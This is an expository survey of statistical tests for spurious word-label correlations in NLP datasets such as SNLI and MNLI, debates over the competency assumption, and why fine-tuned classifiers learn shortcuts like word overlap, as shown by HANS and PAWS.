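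Gardner and colleagues also applied the test to the problem of deciding whether a prepositional phrase attaches to a verb or a noun. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" attaches to the verb, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" attaches to the noun. They searched the training set of the Universal Dependencies English Web Treebank, a collection of web texts with hand-checked grammatical structure, for sentences in which a prepositional phrase follows a verb and its noun phrase and attaches to one of them. Each feature was a combination of verb and preposition, and the labels were "noun" and "verb". The combination of "go" and "for" occurs with both labels. "For dinner and drinks" attaches to the verb in a sentence about going to a lounge, and "for Fujairah" attaches to "year" in one about a great year for Fujairah.

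Many of the combinations that also occur in a contrast set for this treebank were above the cut-off or close to it. A contrast set consists of existing test items that experts have edited slightly, usually in a way that changes the label. A parser had performed inconsistently on this contrast set, and Gardner and colleagues suggest that reliance on these artifacts could explain why, though they did not test this. The evidence for individual combinations is much weaker than for SNLI's common words. They plotted combinations with as few as ten occurrences, and with two equally likely labels, a combination that has the same label all ten times reaches a z of only 3.2.

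They concede that some strongly skewed combinations in the treebank are not artifacts. One is "have" with "of", because a phrase beginning with "of" can attach to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions. English grammar makes the label nearly certain, regardless of the annotators' habits. The test measures only a departure from p0 and cannot identify its cause. In the film-review datasets SST-2 and IMDb, *UNMASK* found ten features per dataset that passed its own statistical filter, with an average precision above 80%. These were sentiment words, which the paper says correlate with the label because the task measures sentiment. Gardner and colleagues would still count them as artifacts, so a significant z shows that a feature is an artifact only if one already accepts an even split as the standard.

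The test is most useful when a designer can still change the data. *Jamp* (2023) built a Japanese NLI dataset about time from templates and ran the test during generation, changing the vocabulary and templates whenever a word became correlated with a label. Most words in the finished dataset show no detectable correlation, with the exception of the name "Vita", which is close to the cut-off. The paper also tested an earlier dataset, Temporal NLI, for comparison and found that a significant number of its words correlate with the labels.

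### Significance is not strength

A high z can come from a strong association or from a large number of occurrences, so a word with a higher z is not necessarily a better predictor. *FinNLI* (2025), which introduces an NLI dataset built from financial texts, reports a z of 94.69 for "may" as a sign of the neutral label in hypotheses written by a Llama model, compared with 68 for "nobody" in SNLI. With p0 = 1/3, z cannot exceed √(2n), so "nobody" could not have scored above 69 even if all 2,381 of its pairs had been contradictions. "May" must occur at least 4,483 times to reach 94.69, and its label share could be much lower than that of "nobody".

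If the label shares stay the same, quadrupling a dataset doubles every z. This explains why Gardner and colleagues found so many fewer artifacts in a random 24% of SNLI. The expected z of every word in the sample is about half its value in the full corpus, so most words with a full-corpus z between 5 and 9 drop below the cut-off. Hardly any word in real text will have exactly equal label shares, so in a large enough dataset the test would flag nearly every common word as an artifact, including many whose association with a label is too weak to matter. The Bonferroni correction does not prevent this, because it corrects only for chance deviations and these are real.

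An analyst can deal with this by reporting the size of the deviation as well as z. Serrano and colleagues took every word with at least 100 occurrences and averaged the absolute gap between its label shares and those expected if the word were uninformative. The average was 0.057 in SNLI and 0.022 in MNLI. In the test for SNLI, a word whose share of one label is 0.057 too high typically reaches significance at about 1,700 occurrences, while a word with a gap of 0.022 needs about 11,000. The average gap can be compared directly between the two corpora, whereas a count of significant words would depend on how often each word occurs.

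Researchers who build on the test often change the cut-off. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, take a fixed number of features with the highest z for each label, which gives a manageable list when almost every feature is significant. *No More Distractions* (2024) replaces the separate z for each label with one statistic per word, which measures how far the word's label distribution is from uniform. This makes the words easy to rank, but researchers then have to look up which label each word favours.

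*UNMASK* requires the association between a feature and a label to be statistically significant and to reach a minimum strength. It measures strength by the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For "never" and contradiction in MNLI, the odds ratio is 2.86. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, then about 59% of those with it are. To test significance, *UNMASK* uses Fisher's exact test, which computes the probability of the counts directly rather than with a normal approximation. Instead of the Bonferroni correction, it uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the features that pass. Every feature must then pass again on held-out examples, which protects against chance findings but not against a habit that affects both sets of examples.

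Statistical significance can also mislead when the aim is to show that a dataset is clean. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) removed question pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, until six surface features such as negation and length barely distinguished true answers from false ones. They report an AUC of 0.528 and a p-value of 0.048. The AUC is the probability that a classifier using these features ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The remaining difference is significant at the usual 5% level, but the AUC shows that it is tiny.

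### Occurrences that are not independent

The formula for z assumes that each occurrence of a word is an independent draw. Gardner and colleagues counted every occurrence separately, even within one example, so a hypothesis that contains "to" twice counts as two pieces of evidence for its label. Annotators who reuse a phrase across many hypotheses also violate this assumption, on a larger scale.

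This matters less the further z is above the cut-off. Suppose a word's occurrences come in groups of m that always share a label. The dataset then contains only n/m independent observations, and the correct z is smaller by a factor of √m. For "nobody", groups of ten would reduce z from 68 to about 22, and groups of about 190 would reduce it to the cut-off. For a word with z = 6, groups of two are enough. So repetition cannot explain the best-known artifacts in SNLI, but it could account for many of the words just above the cut-off.

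SNLI's design also causes an error in the opposite direction. Workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption, so a word in a caption appears with each of the three labels almost equally often, regardless of the workers' habits. Serrano and colleagues count a word as present if it occurs in either sentence, which mixes these balanced occurrences with the informative ones. If a word occurs 1,000 times in hypotheses, half of them in contradictions, and 3,000 times in premises, z is about 11.2 for the hypotheses alone. Including the premises lowers the contradiction share from 50% to 37.5% and z to about 5.6. Counting words in each sentence separately would avoid this.

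Research on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in machine-written text, offers evidence of how badly dependence distorts such tests. A detector counts how many of a text's tokens (words or parts of words) match a secret pattern and computes a z-score against chance. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) tested ten secret keys on 100,000 Wikipedia texts without watermarks and found that the rate of false alarms did not match the theory. It corrected this by counting repeated items only once and replacing the z-test with other statistical tests. *ByteMark* (2026) found a much smaller error with its own watermark. Treating every occurrence as independent gave false-alarm rates close to the theoretical ones on most of five collections of human writing, at cut-offs of 2 and 3. The size of the error evidently varies with the text and the method.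 Neither study examined label shares or anything comparable to repetition by the same annotator.

### Choosing the features

The test can only find artifacts among the features that an analyst thinks to count. Gardner and colleagues say the choice of which features qualify as simple is "somewhat arbitrary", though they consider single words uncontroversial. They removed punctuation, so their analysis could not have detected the kind of cue that *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes. In collections of human- and machine-written scientific English, whitespace and punctuation indicated the source of a text because of how the collectors had processed the files. The paper recommends publishing every dataset with a score for how well such surface features predict the label. Length is another cue that a word list can miss. Namjoo and colleagues found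 that made-up answers in the HaluEval QA benchmark average 11.2 words, while accurate ones average 2.3.

The same z-score works for any feature that is present or absent. Wu and colleagues applied it to pairs of adjacent words, the hypothesis's length, the ratio of its length to the premise's, and the overlap between the two sentences. They also applied it to the predictions of a classifier that sees only the hypothesis, which can pick up cues that nobody has identified. In *FinNLI*, a word overlap above 0.5 had a z-score of 35.18 for entailment even after its makers had filtered the data to weaken such correlations.

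Longer features are harder to test because each one is rarer. Serrano and colleagues sampled 200 adjacent word pairs from QNLI, a two-label dataset about whether a sentence answers a question. The average gap in label share was 0.134, about three times the 0.042 they found for single words. But the single words all occurred at least 100 times, while a word pair only had to occur at least once with each label. An unbiased pair with ten occurrences would have an average gap of about 0.12 by chance, so the difference may be mostly noise.

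*UNMASK* uses a language model to choose the features. The model reads training examples without labels and proposes patterns as short programs that return true or false for any text. In MNLI, this method recovered several known cues, including word overlap for entailment and negation for contradiction. *UNMASK* also compared the method with a PMI ranking on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, where mentions of certain groups of people correlate with the toxic label. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, while the language model's proposals covered six of the dataset's eight defined groups, missing only "male" and "female".

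A list of proposed features still has gaps, because each feature must be expressible as a short program, which excludes topic and style. In one part of RewardBench2, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers from language models, none of the 95 proposed features passed the statistical filter. *UNMASK* notes that the data may have no surface cues, or that the programs may have been unable to express them.

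## Which correlations are harmful: objections to the competency assumption

A high z shows that a word occurs more often with one label than chance allows, but not that a model would make mistakes by using the word. Gardner and colleagues don't distinguish between the two, because under the competency assumption every such correlation is spurious. Serrano and colleagues apply the assumption only to NLI and to duplicate-question detection (deciding whether two questions ask the same thing), where they consider it relatively uncontroversial. In both tasks the label describes a relation between two texts.

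Researchers disagree more about sentiment analysis. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) calls the link between "good" and a positive review a reasonable heuristic, which may fail under negation or sarcasm but usually works. It reserves "spurious correlation" for patterns with little or no linguistic basis, such as the distance between two names in a text when a model uses it to decide how the named things are related.

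### Predicting the label and changing it

Suppose the reviewers on a website like pizza, so "pizza" is correlated with praise, as "amazing" is. Under the competency assumption, the two correlations have the same status. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out two differences between them. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as criticism. Also, "The pizza was amazing" stays positive if "movie" replaces "pizza", but turns negative if "greasy" replaces "amazing".

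These differences correspond to two separate properties. A feature is marginally uninformative if knowing that a text contains it does not help to predict the label, which is the competency condition. The label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature, and nothing else, never changes the label. We can check the first property by counting examples in the dataset, but the second requires outside knowledge because it depends on what label the changed text would have had.

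*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "counterfactual invariance" for requirements such as that a sentiment classifier give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". Of the 287 papers in Bell and Wang's full sample, only 12 used a causal definition like this, while 126 objected to correlations because they fail to generalise.

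### The pizza and sushi grammar

Eisenstein shows that neither property implies the other with a small grammar that generates restaurant reviews. Each review has a food, a verb and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious". The number α, between −1 and 1, controls how strongly the food is tied to the sentiment:

- positive reviews of pizza and negative reviews of sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4
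- negative reviews of pizza and positive reviews of sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4

Two more numbers control negation. A positive review has the form "was delicious" with probability β₊, and otherwise the form "wasn't disappointing". A negative review has the form "was disappointing" with probability β₋, and otherwise the form "wasn't delicious". Half of all reviews are positive, so the share of positive reviews among those with each feature is

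p(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2

p(positive | negated verb) = (1 − β₊)/(2 − β₊ − β₋)

p(positive | positive adjective) = β₊/(1 + β₊ − β₋)

The table gives these shares for four settings. A feature is uninformative when its share is 0.50.

| α | β₊ | β₋ | Pizza | Negated verb | Positive adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
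| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With α = 0.6, "pizza" predicts praise 80% of the time, but changing "pizza" to "sushi" never changes a review's sentiment, so the label is invariant to an informative feature. With α = 0 and both βs at 0.5, no feature is informative. Removing the negation from "The sushi wasn't delicious" still turns a complaint into praise, so the label can also depend on an uninformative feature.

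The food is uninformative only if α = 0. The verb is uninformative only if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective only if β₊ = 1 − β₋, so both are uninformative only if β₊ = β₋ = 1/2. Full balance therefore requires half of all praise to take the form "The pizza wasn't disappointing". A larger grammar adds more conditions, and Eisenstein concludes that full balance would be extremely rare in realistic language.

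He also thinks that Gardner and colleagues are too quick to blame annotators' biases for departures from balance. When α = 0 and both βs are 0.9, the writers avoid negation nine times out of ten, whatever their opinion of the food, so the adjective predicts the label 90% of the time. Someone who applied the rejection model to these reviews would estimate r at about 0.89 for positive adjectives, even though no writer had rejected anything.

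The grammar also shows why an even split is useful. A classifier that reads only the adjective is right in (β₊ + β₋)/2 of cases. It would score 90% on reviews from those writers and 50% on reviews from people who use negation half the time. Eisenstein accepts this as a good reason for the competency condition, since the frequencies of words and constructions change between kinds of text much more readily than word meanings do. He objects that the condition does not separate "pizza" from "delicious". A rule based on "pizza" fails as soon as the reviewers' tastes change, but the link between "delicious" and praise disappears only if negation becomes common or the word changes its meaning.

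He therefore treats an uneven label split as necessary but not sufficient for a correlation to be spurious in the causal sense. In practice, words with a significant z would be candidates, and someone who knows the task would then decide which of them should have no effect on the label.

That decision can be difficult even with a causal model. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many people will mark a product review as helpful. Reviews with a positive tone may get more votes because enthusiastic reviewers write longer, more detailed reviews, which help readers. They may also get more votes because books attract positive reviews and book buyers vote more generously. Tone then correlates with helpfulness partly through the text and partly through the type of product. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide which part is spurious for a given use.

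Neither criterion explains why researchers worried about negation. In the grammar, the verb and the adjective are symmetrical, since changing either one reverses the sentiment and a suitable choice of βs can make either one uninformative. Yet most people would say that "delicious" expresses an opinion and "wasn't" only reverses it. Eisenstein suggests that looking at many tasks at once might justify treating them differently. A model could then be designed to favor having each word inform only a few kinds of label, which would count against a word like "not".

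### Features that a good model has to use

"Not" is also the main example of Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, who compare it with a director's name in a film review. Their comparison uses two quantities from research on causation. For a feature and a label y,

- the probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the label would no longer be y if something else replaced the feature, among examples that have the feature and the label y
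- the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the label would become y if someone added the feature, among examples that have neither the feature nor the label y

The review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with any other director's name, so the name has a low probability of necessity (PN). Adding "Spielberg" to a negative review would not make it positive, so the name's probability of sufficiency (PS) is also low. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant.

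The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". If "not" is blanked out, a reader can no longer tell the correct label, so the probability of necessity (PN) is high. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is low because "not" creates a contradiction only when combined with certain other words. For example, a hypothesis that adds a purpose the premise doesn't mention usually stays neutral when "not" is added to it.

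A good model can ignore the director's name without losing any accuracy. If it ignored "not", it would give the same answer for "The differential will grow" and "The differential will not grow", which have different labels, so it would get at least one wrong. A tester can therefore swap one director for another and expect the same prediction, but removing "not" should often change it. To check whether a model relies on "not" alone, the tester has to keep the word and change the text around it. That brings in other words, which may be the reason the model fails.

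Both quantities depend on the context. "Titanic" is usually irrelevant to the sentiment of a review, but it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". The word "not" often matters to inference, but the premise "The woman was happy" contradicts the hypothesis "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" with or without it. Joshi and colleagues therefore average over contexts. To estimate PN, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples and judged the new labels themselves. They estimated PN at 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for an irrelevant "!!" that they had added to some hypotheses. If each figure is based on 20 examples, its margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points. That is too wide to rank negation against overlap, but both are clearly higher than the estimate for "!!".

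The figure for overlap is high, even though overlap is a well-known shortcut, because changing an overlapping word can change the label. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis makes the pair neutral. Only a replacement with nearly the same meaning preserves the entailment.

Joshi and colleagues read the competency assumption as saying that a model should not rely on a single feature in any way. This goes further than the definition by Gardner and colleagues, who object only to predicting from one feature alone. In the four-text sentiment set, "not" occurs equally often with both labels, but a classifier that understands the texts still has to use it. However, the definition does not separate two reasons why "not" goes with contradiction in NLI: annotators negate the premise out of habit, and negation affects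 whether one sentence follows from another. A label count combines the two, so a dataset builder can't use it to work out how much of the correlation is due to the annotators.

PN and PS cannot replace the label counts either, because they describe what an edit would do to the label, not how well a one-word rule would score. In the restaurant grammar, "pizza" has a PN and a PS of zero, but with α = 0.6 it still predicts the label 80% of the time. A negated verb has a PN and a PS of 1 for the negative label, but in the fully balanced setting only half of the reviews containing one are negative. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which would make the negated verb not spurious at all there. Its PS is 1 because PS only covers reviews that were positive before the negation was added, which leaves out "was disappointing", a phrase that negation turns into praise.

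Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, propose a compromise between removing a feature's influence and leaving it unchanged. They estimate how much the label changes on average when a feature is added and everything else stays the same, and they train the classifier so that its prediction changes by that amount. Their example is a film review that contains the rating "8/10". The rating helps when the rest of the text is ambiguous but misleads when the rest is clearly hostile, so it should influence the prediction without deciding it. The effect is hard to estimate because the writer's opinion of the film affects both the rating and the other words. Real data also lacks many of the necessary comparisons, since a word like "kill" rarely appears in an account of a happy event.

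Some evidence suggests that trained models treat sentiment words differently from the cues in NLI. *UNMASK* used a language model to rewrite texts so that a feature disappeared but the correct label stayed the same, then measured how far a classifier's prediction moved. BERT trained on MNLI depended on nine of ten features, including negation and word overlap. For sentiment words, the same test found no dependence on any of five features in SST-2 or eight in IMDb, and the average shift was below one percentage point. *UNMASK* explains the difference by arguing that negation and overlap, unlike sentiment words, are logically independent of the label. For negation, that claim is hard to reconcile with the PN of 0.8.

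The sentiment result comes from a single training run of one model. The rewriting also had to keep positive reviews positive, so when "amazing" was removed, other praise must have remained or replaced it. The test therefore shows that the classifier did not need the word, but not how it would handle "amazing" in a sarcastic review, the case that worries Gardner and colleagues.

### From single words to longer combinations

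Schwartz and Stanovsky accept the argument about "amazing" but extend it beyond single words. Context can reverse the meaning of "very good", "jaw dropping" or "worst day ever" just as easily, and a model that does not recognise sarcasm will misread a sarcastic text however well it understands the literal meaning. If a correlation is spurious whenever some context can reverse it, then correlations between labels and word pairs or longer combinations are spurious too. Bell and Wang similarly argue that no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so requiring unlimited generalisation would make all correlations spurious.

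Balancing longer combinations eventually removes everything a model could learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Inputs | Label in the original data | Label of the example added to balance pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Like the four-text sentiment set, the original data are balanced for single inputs but not for pairs. To balance the pairs, a builder has to add a copy of each example with the opposite label. Every pair then occurs equally often with each label, and no model can do better than guessing. The same happens in a text dataset if someone balances all combinations up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and still leaves enough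 to learn from.

The four original examples satisfy the competency assumption exactly, so they do not contradict Gardner and colleagues' claim. The data become useless only under a stronger rule, which Gardner and colleagues did not propose. But Gardner and colleagues have no principled reason for stopping at single words. Eisenstein adds that a word is not the same kind of unit in every language. In some languages, a single word can express relations for which English needs a phrase.

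Balancing combinations of words quickly becomes impractical. SNLI's 28,000 distinct words could form 784 million ordered pairs, more than a thousand times the number of examples in the corpus. Most of these pairs never occur, so nobody could balance or even test them. Someone building a test can decide how far to balance by choosing how sophisticated a shortcut the test needs to withstand, as long as the whole text still determines the label. Balancing single words ensures that no one-word rule can beat guessing, and balancing pairs would extend this to two-word rules.

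Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue from the history of benchmarks whose makers filtered out examples that a model solved easily. They describe an arms race in which each round of filtering led to larger models that learned subtler correlations, and then to stricter filtering. The early models scored 59% on SWAG, 47% on HellaSWAG and 79% on WinoGrande, three tests of common sense. Within a year or two, the best scores had reached 86%, 93% and 90%. Filtering therefore did not keep the tests hard for long, but the scores don't show why, because a larger model could also score higher by being better at the task.

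### Default meanings

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing is desirable, even if the right amount exists. Writers leave out much of what readers need, and readers fill the gaps with defaults. Their example is the question "Who is the president of the U.S.?", which they posed in 2022. Without further context, the sensible answer was Joe Biden, but it was Donald Trump if the conversation concerned 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it concerned the first season of *The West Wing*. Common sense also relies on defaults. People are usually happy to receive a gift, although someone may dislike a particular one. If a dataset paired gifts with happiness and unhappiness equally often, a model could not learn this default from it.

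Defaults can mislead, as when people assume Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because it is the country's largest city. Schwartz and Stanovsky still think models should have defaults, except for social stereotypes, such as a link between a profession and a gender. They consider balancing the data appropriate in those cases.

They are less clear about when a model should use its defaults. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased. The model called it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for finding influential words all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the top three. They acknowledge that one sentence proves little about models in general. But the model relied on the usual meaning of words when the context was missing, which is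 behaviour they defend elsewhere. They would prefer a model to abstain or ask the user for more information when it is unsure, and they describe how a model can recognise when a guess is reasonable as an open research question.

### Testing competence and building a classifier

Gardner and colleagues' best reply is their distinction between sorting real film reviews and testing whether a machine understands language. A system may as well use the word "amazing" to sort reviews, but they call the word a "red herring" in a test of understanding.

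For a test, this answers most of the objections. "Pizza" and "delicious" have different causal roles, but a test has to guard against rules based on either word alone. Balancing "not" does not stop a good model from using it in combination with other words. A balanced test also does not penalise a reader for having defaults, provided that each text contains enough context to override them. If that context is missing, as in the sentence about the surprising film, there is no correct label to test against.

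The reply is much weaker for training data. Gardner and colleagues write that data should meet the competency assumption to evaluate systems "and (presumably) to train them", but they give no separate argument for training. Suppose that 90% of real reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and that the other words in some of these reviews give no clue either way. A classifier that had learned to treat "amazing" as positive by default would be right about nine in ten of them, while one trained to treat the word as uninformative would do no better than chance. However, a balanced training set does not necessarily erase what a model learned earlier. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves suggest that large pretrained models may already contain enough world knowledge to need few labelled examples.

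### What a dataset builder should do

A dataset builder might run the z-test on film reviews and find that "Spielberg" and "amazing" are associated with praise, and "not" with criticism. To build a test of competence, Gardner and colleagues would have the builder balance the labels for all three words. They recommend making small edits to existing reviews while monitoring how often the label changes. They also suggest collecting the training and test sets by different procedures, so that quirks of the training set are less likely to help a model on the test set.

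Eisenstein would have the builder first specify which changes to a text should not affect its label. A full causal model of language is not feasible, but a partial one can be enough. For example, the sentiment of a review should not depend on who acted in the film. The same reasoning makes "Spielberg" a clear target for correction, because the name is informative about the label but irrelevant to it. The builder could balance the name across labels in the training data, or swap it in test reviews to see whether predictions change. The correlations for "amazing" and "not" would not need the same treatment.

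Joshi and colleagues would agree about "Spielberg". For "not", they think the main problem is a shortage of examples in which the word combines with others in unusual ways, such as double negation, so the builder should collect more of them instead of trying to make models ignore the word. They acknowledge that their definitions do not determine which training method suits such features, and that measuring PN or PS requires a person to read the edited examples.

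Schwartz and Stanovsky think dataset builders should stop trying to remove every correlation, although they accept that removing some through balancing can improve generalisation. They recommend adding texts with negation, humour, sarcasm and metaphor, and including questions that have no answer so that models can learn to abstain. Where models already perform about as well as people, they would build a large test set instead of a large training set. A builder who followed either their advice or that of Gardner and colleagues would look for more reviews that say "not amazing". Under Schwartz and Stanovsky's advice, the builder would stop once models had enough examples to learn how negation works, whereas under Gardner and colleagues' advice, the builder would continue until "amazing" occurred as often in criticism as in praise.

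## Why trained classifiers fail where the shortcut misleads

A rule that gives the right label for 90% of a dataset scores about 90% on an in-distribution test set, but 0% on the examples where it gives the wrong label. If the rule gives the wrong label for a share q of the test examples, its accuracy is 1 − q.

For the strongest artifacts, an ordinary test set contains almost no examples where the shortcut fails. Only 13 of SNLI's 549,367 training pairs contain "nobody" and have a label other than contradiction. A test set of 10,000 pairs from the same source would include 0.24 such pairs on average, and about four in five such test sets would include none. On those, a classifier that always answered "contradiction" when "nobody" was present would make no errors by doing so.

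### How a shortcut lowers the loss

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's predicted probabilities are from the correct labels. The usual loss for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Suppose there are two possible labels, and 90 of the 100 training examples that contain some feature have the same one. A classifier that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.693. If it learns only to raise the probability of the more common label to 0.9 whenever the feature is present, the average loss on these examples falls by more than half, to 0.325.

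Suppose the classifier has one weight for this feature. Each example pushes the weight up or down by the difference between its label (1 for the usual label, 0 for the unusual one) and the predicted probability. At a probability of 0.5, the 90 usual-label examples push the weight up by 45, while the ten unusual-label examples push it down by 5. At 0.9, the two groups push by 9 in opposite directions, so the weight stops moving. At that point, 71% of the remaining loss comes from the ten unusual-label examples. To reduce that loss, the model has to learn something else that distinguishes these ten examples from the other ninety. It may learn the intended skill, another artifact, or details that let it memorise the ten examples.

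Word overlap in MNLI comes close to this invented case. Among training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counts 2,158 entailments and 261 pairs with another label, so the rule "full overlap means entailment" is right 89% of the time. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a classifier can learn that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction and otherwise keep the overlap rule. All 261 make up only 0.07% of the training set, so mistakes on them hardly change the average loss.

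To check whether classifiers had learned the overlap rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set of 30,000 pairs. The premise contains every word of the hypothesis in all of the pairs but entails it in only half. A BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI failed every item whose hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Earlier research had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think that BERT had the necessary grammatical information but that the MNLI examples were not enough to teach it to use that information for inference.

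The easiest rule to learn also depends on the network's input. McCoy and colleagues tested three other networks, including SPINN, which receives each sentence together with its grammatical tree. SPINN did better than the other three, including BERT, on items where the hypothesis is a run of consecutive words from the premise but not a grammatical unit. This fits the idea that networks rely on whatever features are readily available to them, but the four networks differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

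### Learning from rare counterexamples

The few unusual-label examples in the training set matter a great deal. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, call them minority examples. They fine-tuned five networks on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They also fine-tuned them on QQP, question pairs from the website Quora labelled for whether both questions mean the same thing, and tested them on PAWS. In PAWS, two questions can share all their words and still differ in meaning, as with "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" RoBERTa has the same design as BERT, but its makers trained it on about ten times as much text.

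| Network | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) | QQP accuracy (%) | PAWS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

A classifier that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, so the network without pretraining had learned nothing useful for it. The pretrained networks did better, and Tu and colleagues tested whether this was because of the minority examples in MNLI. They sorted the non-entailment training pairs by word overlap and removed those with the highest overlap first. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained networks were close to guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference. Pretraining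 had therefore made the networks better at learning from the few training pairs that contradict the overlap rule, but they still needed those pairs to reject it. Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailments with full overlap in MNLI, compared with 261 in the earlier count, and both numbers are less than 0.2% of the corpus.

Minority examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes over the training data, the number its makers used, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on minority examples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Stopping when in-distribution accuracy levels off therefore ends training while the model is still learning the minority examples.

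The results on PAWS show that some exceptions are harder to learn than others. QQP contains 247 pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning, yet pretraining brought no clear gain on PAWS. Tu and colleagues then trained the networks directly on up to 11,990 examples of each challenge set. All of them quickly reached 100% on HANS, but even the full set of examples brought them only to about 90% on PAWS. Sentences in PAWS average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complicated grammar. A few hundred counterexamples may be enough to correct a shortcut when the exceptions follow simple templates, but more complex exceptions may require many more.

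### Labels that depend on small edits

Gardner and colleagues explain more abstractly why training data allow shortcuts, treating the correct label as a function of a text's d features. Two texts are neighbours if they differ in exactly one feature. The function's sensitivity at a text is the number of neighbours with a different label, and its overall sensitivity is the highest sensitivity at any text. A rule that depends on one word has a sensitivity of 1, because only changing that word changes the answer. The XOR function has a sensitivity of 2, because changing either of its two inputs changes the result. The extension of XOR to d inputs returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. It has a sensitivity of d and, like XOR, satisfies the competency assumption.

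A random sample hardly ever contains neighbours, which are texts that differ in exactly one feature. Even 50 binary features give about 10¹⁵ possible texts, and 550,000 random draws would contain 0.007 neighbouring pairs on average. Without neighbours, the data cannot show whether changing a single feature changes the label, so a function with low sensitivity can fit the data perfectly even if the true function has high sensitivity. Many measures of complexity rise with sensitivity, so a learning procedure that favours functions that are simple by such a measure will tend to pick the less sensitive one.

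Gardner and colleagues offer this as an informal argument, because real sentences are not uniform draws from all combinations of words and there is no precise measure of how much sensitivity a sampled dataset implies. Other researchers have estimated a task's sensitivity by having a language model generate neighbours. Gardner and colleagues object that such a model can fill in the kinds of text that biased collection left out, which makes the dataset look more informative than it is. The argument implies that a set of small edits with known labels would provide the missing information.

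### Finding single-word artifacts in a trained classifier

Gardner and colleagues also tested whether classifiers learn the artifacts that their z-test finds. They used ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, and RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on RTE, a much smaller NLI dataset. They gave each classifier single words as input, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once the other way round, and averaged the two probabilities it assigned to a label. For each label, they took the words that occur at least 20 times and have their highest z for that label, then compared the 50 with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest.

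The high-z words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment in SNLI, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For entailment in RTE the difference was only 2.2 points, probably because RTE has about a hundredth as much data as SNLI. Gardner and colleagues used one-word inputs because swapping words within real sentences would have produced nonsense, but they caution that such inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a classifier treats the same words in a sentence. Contradiction is also the best guess given only that an SNLI pair contains "nobody". The probe therefore shows that the classifier has learned the correlation, but not that it would follow the word when the rest of the sentence points the other way.

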